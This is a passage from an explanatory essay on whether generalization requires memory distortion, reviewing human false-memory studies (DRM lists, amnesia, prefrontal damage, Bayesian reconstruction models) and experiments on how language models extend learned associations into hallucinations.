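Suppose two students take the test with the couches. Both misplace 27% of details after a correct inference and 21% after a failed one, as in Carpenter and Schacter's first experiment. If one student gets 80% of the inferences right and the other gets 60%, the better student will misplace 25.8% of details overall and the other 24.6%. A gap of 20 percentage points in inference produces a gap of only about one point in errors, and a study would need a very large number of participants to detect it.

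Now suppose the better student also remembers details slightly better, so that both her error rates are three points lower (24% and 18%). She will misplace 22.8% of details overall, fewer than the weaker student, even though each correct inference still raises her risk of error by six points. This second case is probably more realistic, since Warner and colleagues found that people who generalize well usually remember details better.

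The extra errors Carpenter and Schacter found appeared only after people had drawn an inference, and nobody in Warner and colleagues' study drew inferences about the DRM words before recalling them. Warner and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show whether drawing a particular inference causes memory errors, but it does count against the idea that a general talent for inference makes some people's memory generally unreliable.

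### Patients who remember too little to be misled

Studies of brain damage can show whether losing one ability also removes a kind of error. Schacter, Verfaellie and Pradere gave DRM lists to 12 patients with amnesia, a severe loss of memory for recent events, and to 12 people of similar age and education. Half of the patients had Korsakoff syndrome, and the others had brain damage from causes such as encephalitis or a lack of oxygen.

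The patients said they recognized 59% of the lures, compared with 86% in the comparison group. The patients also accepted more of the words unrelated to the lists, so they were not simply more reluctant to say "old". To adjust for this, one can subtract the rate at which each group accepted lures from lists it had never studied (43% for the patients and 29% for the comparison group). That leaves 16 percentage points of false recognition due to the lists in the patients and 57 in the comparison group. Correct recognition, adjusted in a similar way, was 16 points in the patients and 66 in the comparison group.

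Schacter and colleagues concluded that people falsely recognize a lure by using the same information about meaning that helps them recognize the studied words. The amnesic patients had kept little of this information, so it could not mislead them. In a follow-up, *Illusory Memories in Amnesic Patients*, Schacter, Verfaellie and Anes (1997) found the same reduction in false recognition with lures that resembled the studied words in form instead of meaning.

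These results support the shared-process claim and help to choose between the two explanations of the DRM effect. People with amnesia are generally worse than others at remembering where information came from. If poor source monitoring were enough to produce the error, they should have accepted more lures. The association account can explain these results only if patients think of "sweet" less often while listening, or forget that they thought of it.

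Amnesia does not always reduce false recognition. In a 1973 experiment that Schacter and colleagues discuss, patients with Korsakoff syndrome accepted more lures than other people did when each lure, such as "chair", followed only one related word, such as "table". One related word makes the lure only faintly familiar. A healthy person can reject it by remembering that the word she saw was "table", but a patient who has forgotten "table" cannot.

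To show both patterns in one experiment, Schacter, Verfaellie and colleagues (1998) had participants study the same six lists five times, with a recognition test after each round (*When True Recognition Suppresses False Recognition*). In the first round, Korsakoff patients accepted 50% of the lures and their comparison group accepted 89%. Over the next four rounds, both groups recognized more of the words they had studied, but the comparison group accepted fewer and fewer lures while the Korsakoff patients accepted more and more, until the patients accepted more than the comparison group. Among patients with other kinds of amnesia, the rate fluctuated without a clear trend.

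Schacter and colleagues proposed that repetition mainly strengthened the patients' sense of each list's theme, while the healthy participants also learned the individual words and could tell that "sweet" was not among them. A similar pattern appears across 108 published sets of DRM results. Better memory for the real words goes with more false recall when people remember very few of them, but with less when they remember more than about half.

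If errors first rise and then fall as memory improves, that would explain why patients with poor memories can make fewer errors than healthy people, while healthy people with good memories make fewer than those with worse ones. It would also limit what we can conclude from the students in Warner and colleagues' study, who remembered most of the words and so were presumably in the range where errors fall. In people with very poor memories, generalization and false recall might well rise together.

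### Damage that prevents one error and causes another

The best evidence from patients for a trade-off comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Warren, Jones and Duff (2014), in *False recall is reduced by damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, gave DRM lists to seven patients with this damage and 14 healthy people. The patients recalled significantly fewer lures and seemed to recognize somewhat fewer. Warren and colleagues propose that the region normally gives more weight to memories that fit what a person already knows.

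Spalding, Schlichting and colleagues (2018), in *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Necessary for Normal Associative Inference and Memory Integration*, tested associative inference in five patients with damage to this region and ten healthy people. The patients remembered the original pairs of objects about as well as the healthy group but did significantly worse on the indirect links, even though the experimenters had explained beforehand how the objects were related.

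Together, the two studies offer only tentative evidence of a trade-off. Damage to one region left people with fewer false memories and poorer inference, but the groups were very small, and different experiments measured the errors and the inferences. An injury can also impair two separate processes that depend on neighbouring tissue. Moreover, Spalding and colleagues' patients lost some ability to connect events without becoming better at keeping them apart. When the researchers retested the first set of pairs after the inference test, the patients' memory for them had unexpectedly declined, possibly because the pairs they had learned later interfered.

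*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of brain injury studies, links clinical confabulation to this same region, especially its rearmost part and the neighbouring basal forebrain. Damage to much the same part of the brain can therefore make people less likely to recall "sweet" but more likely to describe events that never happened. Some patients act on their false beliefs, for example by leaving to catch a train to a job they had when they were young.

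Both results can be true because the patients differed. Spalding and colleagues chose people who had normal memory on standard tests and had been injured 11 to 39 years earlier. The exact location of the damage may also matter. But it is hard to see how a single tendency to confabulate, which injury raises or lowers, could account for both results.

The results make more sense if one separates producing a false candidate from asserting it. A person has to grasp the theme of the list to produce the candidate "sweet", so an injury that weakens the influence of such themes should make people produce it less often. The review links clinical confabulation to failures in monitoring memories and in searching for them strategically, which would lead people to assert false candidates they might otherwise reject. The man who sets out for his old job has probably retrieved a real memory and failed to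 notice that it belongs to another time of his life, and he does not seem to have generalized from anything.

The amnesic patients in the 1996 experiment made a milder error of the same sort. Of the wrong words they recalled, excluding the lures, 30% came from lists they had heard earlier, against 2% in the comparison group. Yet these patients were less prone than healthy people to falsely recognizing lures.

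Evidence about DRM errors does not automatically apply to clinical confabulation. DRM errors depend on a clearly useful ability, and people who lose it also remember fewer of the real words. Nothing comparable seems to be true of clinical confabulation. A patient who stopped setting out for his old job would not have to give up any ability to learn or infer, so it is misleading to describe his error as an unavoidable result of generalization.

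### Checking a memory before reporting it

Healthy people check what comes to mind, and some of this checking produces measurable brain activity. Fandakova and Dennis (2024), in *Introduction to the special issue*, summarize a study that recorded electrical activity from the scalp during a DRM test. When participants correctly rejected a lure, the recordings showed a stronger late slow wave over the front and centre of the head. Fandakova and Dennis take this as a sign that participants were evaluating the word after it had come to mind.

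Researchers have explained to participants how DRM lists work and asked them not to report related words they had not heard, but these warnings had very little effect on false recall or recognition. The lists are unusually hard to check against memory, because someone who clearly remembers hearing "candy" and "honey" still can't rule out that she also heard "sweet."

People may remember the details that distinguish one picture from a similar one and still fail to use them. Guerin, Robbins and colleagues (2012), in *Retrieval Failure Contributes to Gist-Based False Recognition*, showed 32 people 144 pictures of objects for half a second each. Participants then saw three pictures at a time and either chose the one they had studied or said that all three were new. When the three included a new picture of a kind of object they had studied, such as a different wrench, but not the original, they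 wrongly chose the new picture 41% of the time. When the original was also there, they chose the new one only 12% of the time. If they had remembered only the gist, they would have chosen the two about equally often.

A second experiment tested whether participants had just needed a reason to look closely. This time some trials showed two new wrenches side by side without the original. Eye movements showed that participants compared the two carefully, but they still made as many false identifications as when there was only one. They seem to have needed to see the original again to retrieve the details that set it apart. Guerin and colleagues point out a similar pattern in police line-ups, where witnesses often pick an innocent person if the culprit is absent but often choose correctly if he is present.

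These errors therefore did not come from a memory that had kept only the pattern and lost the details. That is encouraging for reducing false memories without harming generalization, but the remedy requires seeing the original picture again, and a person who could do that would seldom need to rely on her memory of it.

A more practical way for people to avoid errors is to leave out what they are unsure of. The psychologists Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith compared tests on which participants had to answer every question with tests on which they could skip some, as a language model does when it abstains. Participants who could skip questions gave considerably more accurate answers. When the experimenters raised the reward for accuracy, the answers became more accurate still, and a quarter of the participants made no errors in the answers they gave.

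In Koriat and Goldsmith's model, a person estimates how likely a candidate answer is to be right and reports it only if the estimate exceeds a threshold. When more is at stake, she sets the threshold higher. She also withholds some right answers she is unsure of, which is the kind of loss that premise 4 describes. How many right answers she withholds depends on how well her confidence separates them from wrong ones.

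For most of what people recall, a threshold for reporting a word separates true memories from false ones fairly well. Across the 108 sets of DRM results, participants recalled about half of the words on the lists and a third of the lures, yet on average 89% of the words they reported had been on the lists. The lures are the exception because they feel just like words the person heard. Raising the threshold would remove many of a person's doubtful guesses but not a lure such as "sweet".

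## Why a memory that relies on patterns distorts details

People falsely recall "sweet" because the word fits the pattern of the list they studied. Human memory may rely heavily on patterns despite such errors because they make it more accurate overall. If so, even the best possible memory of limited precision would distort some of what it holds.

The idea that people rebuild their memories instead of replaying them goes back at least to the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett. In *Remembering* (1932), he described giving students a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", and asking them to retell it after various delays. The students changed the story to fit what they already knew. Bartlett's experiment shows that knowledge alters memories, but not whether the changes make them more accurate overall, because the overall accuracy of a retelling is hard to measure. Accuracy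 is easier to measure when people recall a position or a size, because researchers can calculate how far each answer is from the truth.

### The best guess from a blurred memory

In 1991 Huttenlocher, Hedges and Duncan asked people to report where they had seen a dot in a circle. People mentally divided the circle into quarters and misplaced the dots towards a central point in each quarter. The researchers explained this with an early form of the category adjustment model, in which a person has an inexact memory of the particular dot (the trace) and some knowledge of its category, in this case the quarter. As Hemmer and Steyvers (2009) summarize the model, the person's answer is a weighted average of the two, which "cleans up" the noisy trace.

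The mathematics is simplest for a single quantity. Xu, Hemmer and Zhang (2024), in *Towards a Generalized Bayesian Model of Reconstructive Memory*, set out a version of the model from 2000, which Huttenlocher and two colleagues tested by asking people to recall the width of a fish in a picture. Suppose that the widths follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a spread (standard deviation) of 10. A person's trace of any one fish is right on average but has random noise, also with a standard deviation of 10. She answers with

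answer = w × category average + (1 − w) × trace,

where w is the weight she gives to the average. A larger w removes more of the noise but pulls unusual fish further from their true width. For a fish of true width T, the mean squared error is

w²(T − 50)² + (1 − w)² × 100.

The first term comes from the pull towards the average and the second from the remaining noise. Across all the fish, (T − 50)² averages 100, so the overall error is 100w² + 100(1 − w)². This is smallest when w is one half. In general, the best weight is

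w = noise² / (noise² + spread²).

With a weight of one half, the person recalls a fish of width 70 as 60 on average. Her mean squared error over all the fish falls from 100 to 50. But for the fish at 70, it rises from 100 to 125, because the pull toward the average contributes 100 and the remaining noise contributes 25. Using the average improves her memory of the roughly 92% of fish that are within about 17 units of it and worsens her memory of the other 8%. A smaller weight on the average would help with the unusual fish but make her worse at the ordinary ones.

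For a given amount of noise, then, there is a real trade-off. But the size of the distortion depends heavily on how noisy the trace is:

| Noise in the trace | Best weight on the average | Average answer for a true 70 | Mean squared error, trace alone | Mean squared error, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 66 | 25 | 20 |
| 10 | 50% | 60 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 80% | 54 | 400 | 80 |

If the trace had no noise, the best weight would be zero and there would be no distortion. The person would still know that fish average 50 and could use this to guess the width of a fish she had never seen. So in this model, distortion arises because someone with an imprecise memory does well to fill the gap with a pattern, not because learning the pattern itself distorts memory.

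People seem to rely more on patterns as their memory traces fade. *Schematic memories develop quickly, but are not expressed unless necessary* (2020) found that people remembered the positions of images more precisely if the images were close to the centre of their category. This advantage was larger after a week, but not after a day. The paper attributes the change to weaker memories of the individual images rather than stronger knowledge of the categories.

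"Best" in this model means the lowest squared error over all items, which is not always what matters. A detective who asks a witness about a suspect's height learns little from an answer pulled towards the average man's height, because an unusual height would do more to narrow the search.

### Unusual items that people protect

Under the formula, the average should pull an item more strongly the further away the item is. But in the experiments from 2000, the pull grew with distance only at first, then levelled off or shrank for the most extreme items. Xu and colleagues suggest that people also judge whether an item belongs to the category. Their model adds a second, catch-all category for atypical items, with so wide a spread that it provides almost no information about an item's size.

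In one of their simulations, the ordinary category has an average of 50 and a spread of 10, while the catch-all has an average of 150 and a spread of 200. If the noise is 10, as in the example above, a trace of 70 gives an answer of about 62, compared with 60 without the catch-all. A trace of 90 gives about 86 instead of 70, because a fish that wide is probably not an ordinary member of the category. Knowing where a pattern fails lets people use it elsewhere with less error, as it does for a learner of English who knows which verbs are irregular. But the catch-all mainly protects items that are plainly unusual, and the answer for the fish at 70 keeps most of the original distortion.

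Tompary and Thompson-Schill (2021), in *Semantic influences on episodic memory distortions*, found a similar difference when typicality had nothing to do with size. Participants learned where pictures belonged on a grid. Most pictures from the same category, such as birds, were near each other, but some were elsewhere. In three experiments, participants shifted these misplaced pictures further towards the rest of their category if they showed typical members, such as robins, than atypical ones, such as ostriches. In an earlier report on the work, they also found that participants placed pictures more precisely when the pictures were near others in their category. Knowing where most of a category belonged therefore helped participants place most pictures but misled them about the few that were elsewhere.

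*Disruption of Anterior Temporal Lobe Reduces Distortions in Memory From Category Knowledge* (Tompary, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reports that these distortions shrink when researchers disrupt the front part of the temporal lobe, an area that supports general knowledge. The effect doesn't require a lifetime's knowledge, as recalling "sweet" probably does. *Object Feature Memory Is Distorted by Category Structure* (2024) reports that newly learned categories can quickly distort people's memories, though unique features are distorted less.

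Some researchers doubt that a category's average causes the pull in experiments on size. *Central tendency biases must be accounted for* (2021) describes an unresolved dispute in which critics argue that people's answers drift towards the items they saw most recently. Relying on recent items would be cruder than the method the model proposes, but it could still reduce error. If the person in the fish example gave the previous fish a weight of one third and remembered it perfectly, her mean squared error would fall from 100 to about 67, compared with 50 if she used the true average.

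### When the pattern is a rule

The patterns that distort memory may be more complex than an average. In *A Framework for Predicting Memory Errors with a Bayesian Model*, DeStefano, Brady and Vul (2021) propose that people falsely remember an item to the extent that they would generalize to it from the items they saw. On this view, someone who has half-forgotten the numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40 is unlikely to think that 23 was among them, even though it is close to 20 and 30. She might more easily accept 80, which is further away but is a multiple of 10.

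Their proposal builds on a mathematical model of generalization in which a person considers several rules that might have produced the numbers. Among the rules that fit, the person gives more weight to those that allow fewer numbers. For example, the rule "multiples of ten up to 100" allows ten numbers, while "whole numbers from 10 to 40" allows 31. Four random draws are about 92 times as likely to produce 10, 20, 30 and 40 under the first rule as under the second. The person then judges a new number by the total weight of the rules that include it.

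To study how people generalize, DeStefano and colleagues showed them 60 sets of four numbers and asked for other numbers that belonged with each set. They analysed answers from 171 people. In a second experiment, 91 people saw each set for 150 milliseconds and, two seconds later, chose which of three numbers had been in it. One was correct, one was the number that people in the first experiment had suggested most often for that set, and one was a number they had rarely suggested. Participants chose correctly 64% of the time. When they were wrong, they chose the popular suggestion more often than the rare one. This was true for sets built on ranges, multiples and even rules that people find hard to spot.

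DeStefano and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because they had not yet fitted a full model to the errors. The numbers also appeared so briefly that some participants may have made a sensible guess without ever reading all four. The results predict which errors people make, not how many, so they are compatible with Warner and colleagues' finding that people who generalize better do not falsely recall more words.

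### Choosing what to keep

The category adjustment model takes the blur in memory as given. Nagy, Török and Orbán (2020), in *Optimal forgetting*, ask what a memory with limited space should keep. They start from rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of compression that loses information. The rate is the storage used for each item, and the distortion is the average error in reconstructing the item from what was stored. Each rate has a lowest possible distortion. For a quantity that follows a bell curve, such as the width of the fish, each extra bit of storage per fish cuts the lowest possible mean squared error to a quarter, but no finite number of bits brings it to zero.

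Compressing well requires knowing what is common and what is rare, which the brain has to learn from experience. Nagy and colleagues argue that the brain compresses events with the same general knowledge it uses to understand them. It uses this knowledge to decide which facts are important enough to keep. They think this explains why human memory errors look so unlike the blocky edges in a heavily compressed photograph. A person who misremembers a scene usually describes something that could well have been there.

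Nagy and colleagues use chess to test this idea. In a standard experiment, players look at a position for less than ten seconds and then rebuild it from memory. If players use their knowledge of chess to compress positions, stronger players should make fewer errors with positions from real games but lose this advantage when the pieces are shuffled. The researchers trained a neural network to compress positions from an online database of games and report that their approach accounts for the effects of expertise on memory.

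On this theory, a player who learns more of the patterns in chess will remember most positions better with the same amount of storage. If the simple trade-off claim were right, her errors would grow with her knowledge. The theory instead predicts more errors on positions that no sensible game would produce, because a code that suits real games is a poor code for those.

### A fast store that trains a slow one

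The explanation so far has involved only one blurred trace for each event. But a brain, or any other system, could store exact details in one place and general patterns in another. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly made the classic case for this division in 1995, in their theory of complementary learning systems. They argued that a single network has trouble doing both, because large changes after every event overwrite what it learned before, while small changes let it learn what many events have in common but not remember something that happened once. In their theory, the hippocampus learns single events quickly, and the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly as the hippocampus replays them.

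*A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (Spens and Burgess, 2024) simulates a version of this idea. Its fast store memorizes each picture after one exposure. When given random noise, the store reproduces pictures it has memorized, which stands in for replay during rest. These replayed pictures train a second, generative network, which reduces each picture to 20 numbers, rebuilds the picture from them and adjusts its connections to bring the result closer to the original.

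Twenty numbers are too few to record every point in a picture separately, so the network learns the main ways in which the pictures differ, such as the shape and colour of an object. This also lets it produce new pictures. Spens and Burgess subtracted the numbers for a picture with a cylinder from those for a picture with a sphere, added the result to the numbers for another picture with a cylinder, and got a new picture with a sphere. They could also read an object's shape from the 20 numbers more accurately as training went on.

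The same network distorted what it recalled. After it learned from handwritten digits, the digits it recalled looked more typical than the originals, and two examples of the same digit looked more alike, even though the training images had no labels. When the researchers gave it scenes viewed from unusually close up or far away, it shifted them towards the usual distance. There is evidence that people do the same, although psychologists dispute it. With word lists instead of pictures, the simulation often recalled the related word that was missing from the list, and did so more often after longer lists, as people do.

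A fuller version of the model reduces this distortion. For each picture, the fast store keeps a summary that the generative network can expand, plus any details that the network predicted badly. In one test, the researchers added white squares to familiar scenes. The network rebuilt the scene from the summary, and the fast store supplied the squares. When the researchers lowered the error threshold for storing a detail, the store kept more details, which made recall more accurate but took up more space.

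This version protects details that the pattern fails to predict, but it may do less for details that are only slightly odd. In a later paper, Spens and Burgess suggest that people may be especially prone to forget moderately surprising details, which are too ordinary for the fast store to keep and too unusual for the network to rebuild. They have not simulated this, but it matches the fish example, where the fish at 70 is remembered poorly and a much wider one relatively well.

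Spens and Burgess write that the generative network, one part of their system, "necessarily introduces distortion compared to the initial memory system." They assume that the brain can discard the exact record once the network can rebuild an event well enough, but they did not simulate decay, deletion or any limit on the fast store. The recalled digits looked too typical even though that store still held exact copies, because the researchers used the generative network for recall. A brain with limited storage may have to rely on the network in this way, but then its errors come from the storage limit and not from generalization itself.

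Weinan Sun and colleagues argued in 2023 that the brain should transfer a memory from the fast system, the hippocampus, to the slow one, the neocortex, only as far as this helps with new cases. Most events include accidental details, and a slow network that learns to reproduce them will wrongly predict that they will recur, so they are better left in the hippocampus. If this is right, keeping exact details can harm generalization when the pattern-learning network has to store them, but need not when another system does.

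### Stories retold by a language model

Spens and Burgess (2026), in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, extended the model from pictures to stories, using the language model Mistral 7B as the slow network. For each story, the fast store kept a very short numerical summary, the gist, and could add the phrases that were hardest for the language model to predict from that gist. For a story about a girl's visit to an aquarium, the store kept the gist and the fact that she took a nap on the way. The language model then rebuilt the story, but added that her favourite part was the shark tank.

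When the store kept more of the surprising phrases, the retelling was closer to the original, but the memory took more space. This is a trade-off between accuracy and storage, which is different from one between accuracy and generalization.

They next trained the language model on its own reconstructions, to simulate the slow transfer of memories to the neocortex. One story was about Jane, who overslept on the first day of a new job and arrived an hour late. Before this training, the model had no access to the story and guessed that traffic had delayed her. Afterwards it correctly answered that she had overslept. But when it retold the story, it also had her struggling to find the office, which was not in the original. The model had added that detail when it first rebuilt the story from its gist, and the training preserved it.

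The researchers also used Bartlett's folk tale. They trained separate copies of the model on Wikipedia articles, each on a different subject, and then on the tale. A copy trained on health articles added a doctor who bandaged the man's wound, and one trained on sport had the men play football. The copies added more new words when the researchers allowed less probable continuations, but they distorted the tale even when limited to the most probable one.

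These results show that such a system is enough to produce errors like those Bartlett found. They are weaker evidence that people's errors arise in the same way, and Spens and Burgess do not argue that language models mirror the brain. As their model learned new stories, it also forgot old ones faster than people would be expected to.

The last simulations are the most relevant to whether generalization requires distortion. Spens and Burgess trained a smaller language model, GPT-2, on routes through 100,000 grids of nine places. Every grid had the same layout, but the places in each one had new random names. The model learned the layout well enough to complete routes through grids it had never seen, including larger ones. In a harder test, it had to combine two remembered routes. For example, one might go east from "ab" to "cd" and then south to "ef", and the other west from "ef" to "gh",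 which means "ab" is north of "gh".

The model did best on these problems when the fast store supplied the two routes and the trained network worked out the answer. Each did worse alone. In these tests the fast store kept the routes uncompressed, so the system drew new conclusions from exact memories. The task is small and artificial, but it shows that a learned system can generalize well without first blurring its records. The participants in Carpenter and Schacter's experiments did something comparable when they answered questions about the couches before making the correct inference.

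### How sure a distorted memory should be

The mathematics doesn't require people to be certain of a distorted memory, because the formula that gives the best answer also gives its likely error. In the fish example, the mean squared error with the best weight is 50, so a typical error is about 7, the square root of 50. If the person says "60, give or take 7" with about 68% confidence, she is calibrated, because the true width will be in that range about 68% of the time.

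But she is calibrated only across all the fish together. For unusual fish, such as those that are really 70 wide, the same range contains the true width only about 28% of the time, so she is overconfident about them even though she states her uncertainty honestly. She can't correct for this because she can't tell from a blurred trace which fish those are.

If some traces are noisier than others, the person should be less sure of the memories that patterns have distorted most. With noise of 5, the memory of a true 70 shifts by 4 on average, and the typical error is about 4.5. With noise of 20, it shifts by 16, and the typical error is about 9. People seem to have some sense of this, since they report less confidence when typical examples have distorted what they recall (*A reduction in self-reported confidence accompanies the recall of memories*, 2024).

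They do not always manage it, as their confidence in missing words like "sweet" shows. Brain damage can make such errors more common. *Shared processes resolve competition within and between episodic and semantic memory* (2018) describes patients with damage to the lower left part of the frontal lobe. These patients remembered studied pairs better when the items were related in meaning, but related distractors caused them unusually many false memories. They were also disproportionately confident in answers that fitted what they already knew.

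## How language models generalize and hallucinate from the same learned associations

Carpenter and Schacter's participants linked a man with a boy through a toy truck, and some then placed the boy's couch in the man's room. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports what is probably the closest equivalent experiment with language models. It tests whether a model that correctly extends a link between facts to new people will also extend a meaningless one.

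The researchers invented 100 people and divided them into five groups of 20. Everyone in a group lived in the same city and spoke the same language. The researchers then took trained language models and trained them a little further, or fine-tuned them, on short sentences such as "Alice lives in Paris." The sentences gave the city of all 100 people but the language of only four people in each group. The researchers then tested which language the models predicted for each of the other 80 people.

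The test question about which language Raul speaks mentions neither his city nor Alice, so the model has to combine facts it learned in training. This ability is called out-of-context reasoning because the facts are not in the context, the text the model is currently processing.

In the version where Parisians speak French, the right answer about Raul counts as generalization. In another version, the researchers gave each city a wrong language, so that Parisians spoke Mandarin. In three more, they linked country of birth with programming language, profession with a disliked colour, and sport with a taste in music. If a model extended any of these four links to new people, the researchers counted its answer as hallucination.

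Each model's score was the mean rank of the expected answer across the 80 people. For each person, the model gave a probability to ten candidates, such as the five cities and the five languages. The rank is the number of candidates with a higher probability than the expected answer, so 0 means that the expected answer came first. If the answer was a language, a model that ranked all five languages above the cities but ordered the languages at random would average 2.

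| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

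With four complete examples per group, all five models extended the real link almost perfectly. They also extended most of the false or arbitrary links to some degree, with 17 of those 20 scores better than 2.

The scores for the false and arbitrary links are close to a worst case. Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates, which set how far each training step adjusts the model, and reported results from the one that gave the lowest mean rank for each model and link. They note that the results are sensitive to the learning rate, so the arbitrary links might spread less at a different one.

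The real link also had an advantage because the models' earlier training data already included the fact that Parisians speak French. The models might therefore have answered correctly about Raul without training on the examples about Alice, whereas they could learn the arbitrary links only from the new examples. The comparison is consistent with a single mechanism producing both kinds of answer, but does not establish one.

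In another test with real people's names, the researchers randomly paired ten birthplaces with ten sports and trained the models on both facts for half of 500 people. For the other half, the paired sport's mean rank ranged from 0.68 to 3.30, compared with 4.5 for random guessing among the ten sports.

### Why training carries a link to new people

To show how one mechanism could produce both results, Huang and colleagues analysed a very small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It has a single layer. Asked what Raul speaks, it scores each possible answer by adding two numbers:

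score of an answer = score from "Raul" + score from "speaks".

The word "speaks" can favour languages over cities, but it adds the same scores whoever the sentence is about, so it cannot indicate which language Raul speaks. That information has to come from the name "Raul", but the training sentences give only his city.

The network gets these scores by multiplying two grids of numbers, the value matrix and the output matrix. Researchers can train the two separately or merge them into one grid from the start. Both versions can store exactly the same scores, but training leads them to different ones. A simplified case with two people shows why:

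| | Paris | French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | ? |

Many solutions fit the training data, and gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the network, tends towards a "small" one. With a merged matrix, this is the one whose entries have the smallest sum of squares. Putting a 0 in the empty cell gives a sum of 3 and putting a 1 there gives 4, so the cell stays at 0 and the network does not favor French.

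With separate matrices, training instead favours the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the strengths of the independent patterns needed to build the grid. If the empty cell is 1, the two rows are identical, so one pattern produces both and the norm is 2. If it is 0, two patterns are needed and the norm is about 2.24. Training therefore favours 1, which gives Raul the same language as Alice.

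Huang and colleagues prove that their one-layer network scores the expected answer higher than every other answer if the training data gives both facts for at least one person in each group. The guaranteed lead is the square root of the ratio of people with both facts to people with only one, up to a maximum of 1. With four people who have both facts and 16 who have only one, as in the main experiment, the lead would be at least 0.5, compared with at least 1 for facts stated in training. In a simulation with 20 groups of four people and one complete example per group, both versions of the network learned the training facts perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices gave the right answers about the other 60 people.

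The proof treats every name and answer as a symbol without meaning, so it applies equally to French and to a programming language. Merging the matrices removes both the good inference and the bad one. The trade-off claim is therefore true for this network, at least for this way of preventing the error.

But the network's only information about its symbols is which ones appeared together. It is like the learner who can't tell which English verbs are irregular and can only use the "-ed" rule more or less often. A large language model has been trained on a lot of text about countries and programming languages, which might help it tell a meaningful link from an accidental one. The theory covers only one layer with a simplified form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier words. Huang and colleagues leave deeper networks to future work.

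### Whether the arbitrary answer is a mistake

One of the invented people, Daniel Gray, was born in Brazil and codes in Assembly. Suppose he is one of the four people from Brazil whose programming language appears in the training data. The other three also code in Assembly, and the four examples from each of the other countries also share one language. A learner with no other information would be right to expect the next Brazilian to code in Assembly. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for such cases, puts the chance at five in six after four examples out of four.

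The answer key follows the same rule. When a model says that another Brazilian codes in Assembly, Huang and colleagues score the answer as matching the "ground truth". They still call it a hallucination, because being born in Brazil does not cause anyone to code in Assembly. The person is invented, so nothing outside the experiment makes the statement false either.

The experiment shows how readily models extend a coincidence. If a model's training text happened to mention four Brazilian programmers who all used Assembly, extending the pattern to a fifth would often produce a false statement. A person who knew something about programming would give such a small sample little weight. The model's mistake would be to neglect other knowledge, which a better learner could avoid without giving up induction.

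An invented birthday is a different kind of error because the model has not extended a link from similar cases. No pattern in other people's birthdays points to July 3 for Adam Kalai. The two errors also need different checks. Asking DeepSeek-V3 for the date three times exposed its guesses because the answers changed, but a model that has learned to link Brazil with Assembly would probably give the same answer every time.

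Huang and colleagues also measured only where the expected answer ranked among the ten candidates. They did not let the model abstain, and an answer can rank first while having a low probability. The results are therefore relevant to premise 2 of the argument against training hallucination away, that one process produces both true and false candidates. They provide little evidence for or against premise 4, that a model cannot withhold the false candidates without also losing true ones.

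### When one new fact spills over

Several studies have found that fine-tuning a model on new knowledge encourages hallucination, and Huang and colleagues cite Gekhman and colleagues (2024) among them. The most detailed later experiments on how learning a new fact affects a model's existing knowledge are in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025).

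Researchers taught a model 1,320 short texts, each separately, ranging from plain truths to random strings of words. One text was a fanciful passage about hurricanes that ended by linking joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards, the model also used "vermilion" for human skin, sand and polluted water, which it described as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion." Showing the model a text three times, spread out among other training examples, was enough to cause this kind of spillover.

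Unlike the link between Brazil and Assembly, this association had no support in the data, since a sentence about joy is not evidence about polluted water. Learning about vermilion also had much less effect on answers about countries or jobs than on answers about colours.

Sun and colleagues could predict the spillover from how surprising the key word was to the model before training. If the model had given "vermilion" a probability below about one in 1,000 at that point in the text, the word tended to spread to other questions. Above that level, it hardly spread. This held across three families of models. They measured spillover as the ratio of the word's probability after training to its probability before, which can make a small change look large. A hundredfold rise might take a word from one in a million to one in 10,000, and few users would ever see it. But in their examples, the wrong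 word sometimes did appear in answers.

They then reduced the spillover in two ways. One was to rewrite the text so that intermediate descriptions led up to the surprising word. For the 48 texts that had spread most, this cut the spillover score by a median of 75% in Google's PaLM 2 and 50% in a Gemma model and a Llama model. Adding the logical consequences of the new fact to the training text helped less.

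The other method was to discard the largest 8% of the changes that training made to the model's connections. In PaLM 2, this cut spillover by a median of 96%. The model still learned the text almost as well and did not get worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text. Sun and colleagues found the method by accident and do not know why it works.

These results weaken the idea that a model cannot learn without spillover. They do not show whether it can avoid spillover and still generalize from what it learned, because remembering a text and predicting Wikipedia do not require new inferences. A fuller test would teach a model that a woman has moved to Paris, apply the same fixes, and check whether the model could still work out which country she lives in.

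### The link from Paris to France and from Indianapolis to India

In *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, Peng, An and colleagues (2025) studied almost the same kind of inference, but without those fixes. They gave Llama 3 models thousands of prompts of the form "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of", with different words in place of X. For each X, they scored how strongly the model favoured each city and country. They then looked for a fixed set of weights that would predict the country scores from the city scores.

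The weights predicted the country scores well, with a correlation of 0.89 in a model with 3 billion connections. They also showed which countries the model associated with each city. Shanghai's largest weight was on China, but Indianapolis's was on India, probably because the names look alike. Indianapolis's weight on the United States was slightly negative.

Peng and colleagues next trained the model on new facts about where people lived. When it learned someone's city, it correctly updated its answer about their country in 54% of cases, compared with less than 1% by chance. Errors often followed the wrong weights. For example, a model that learned that someone lived in Indianapolis then answered that she lived in India.

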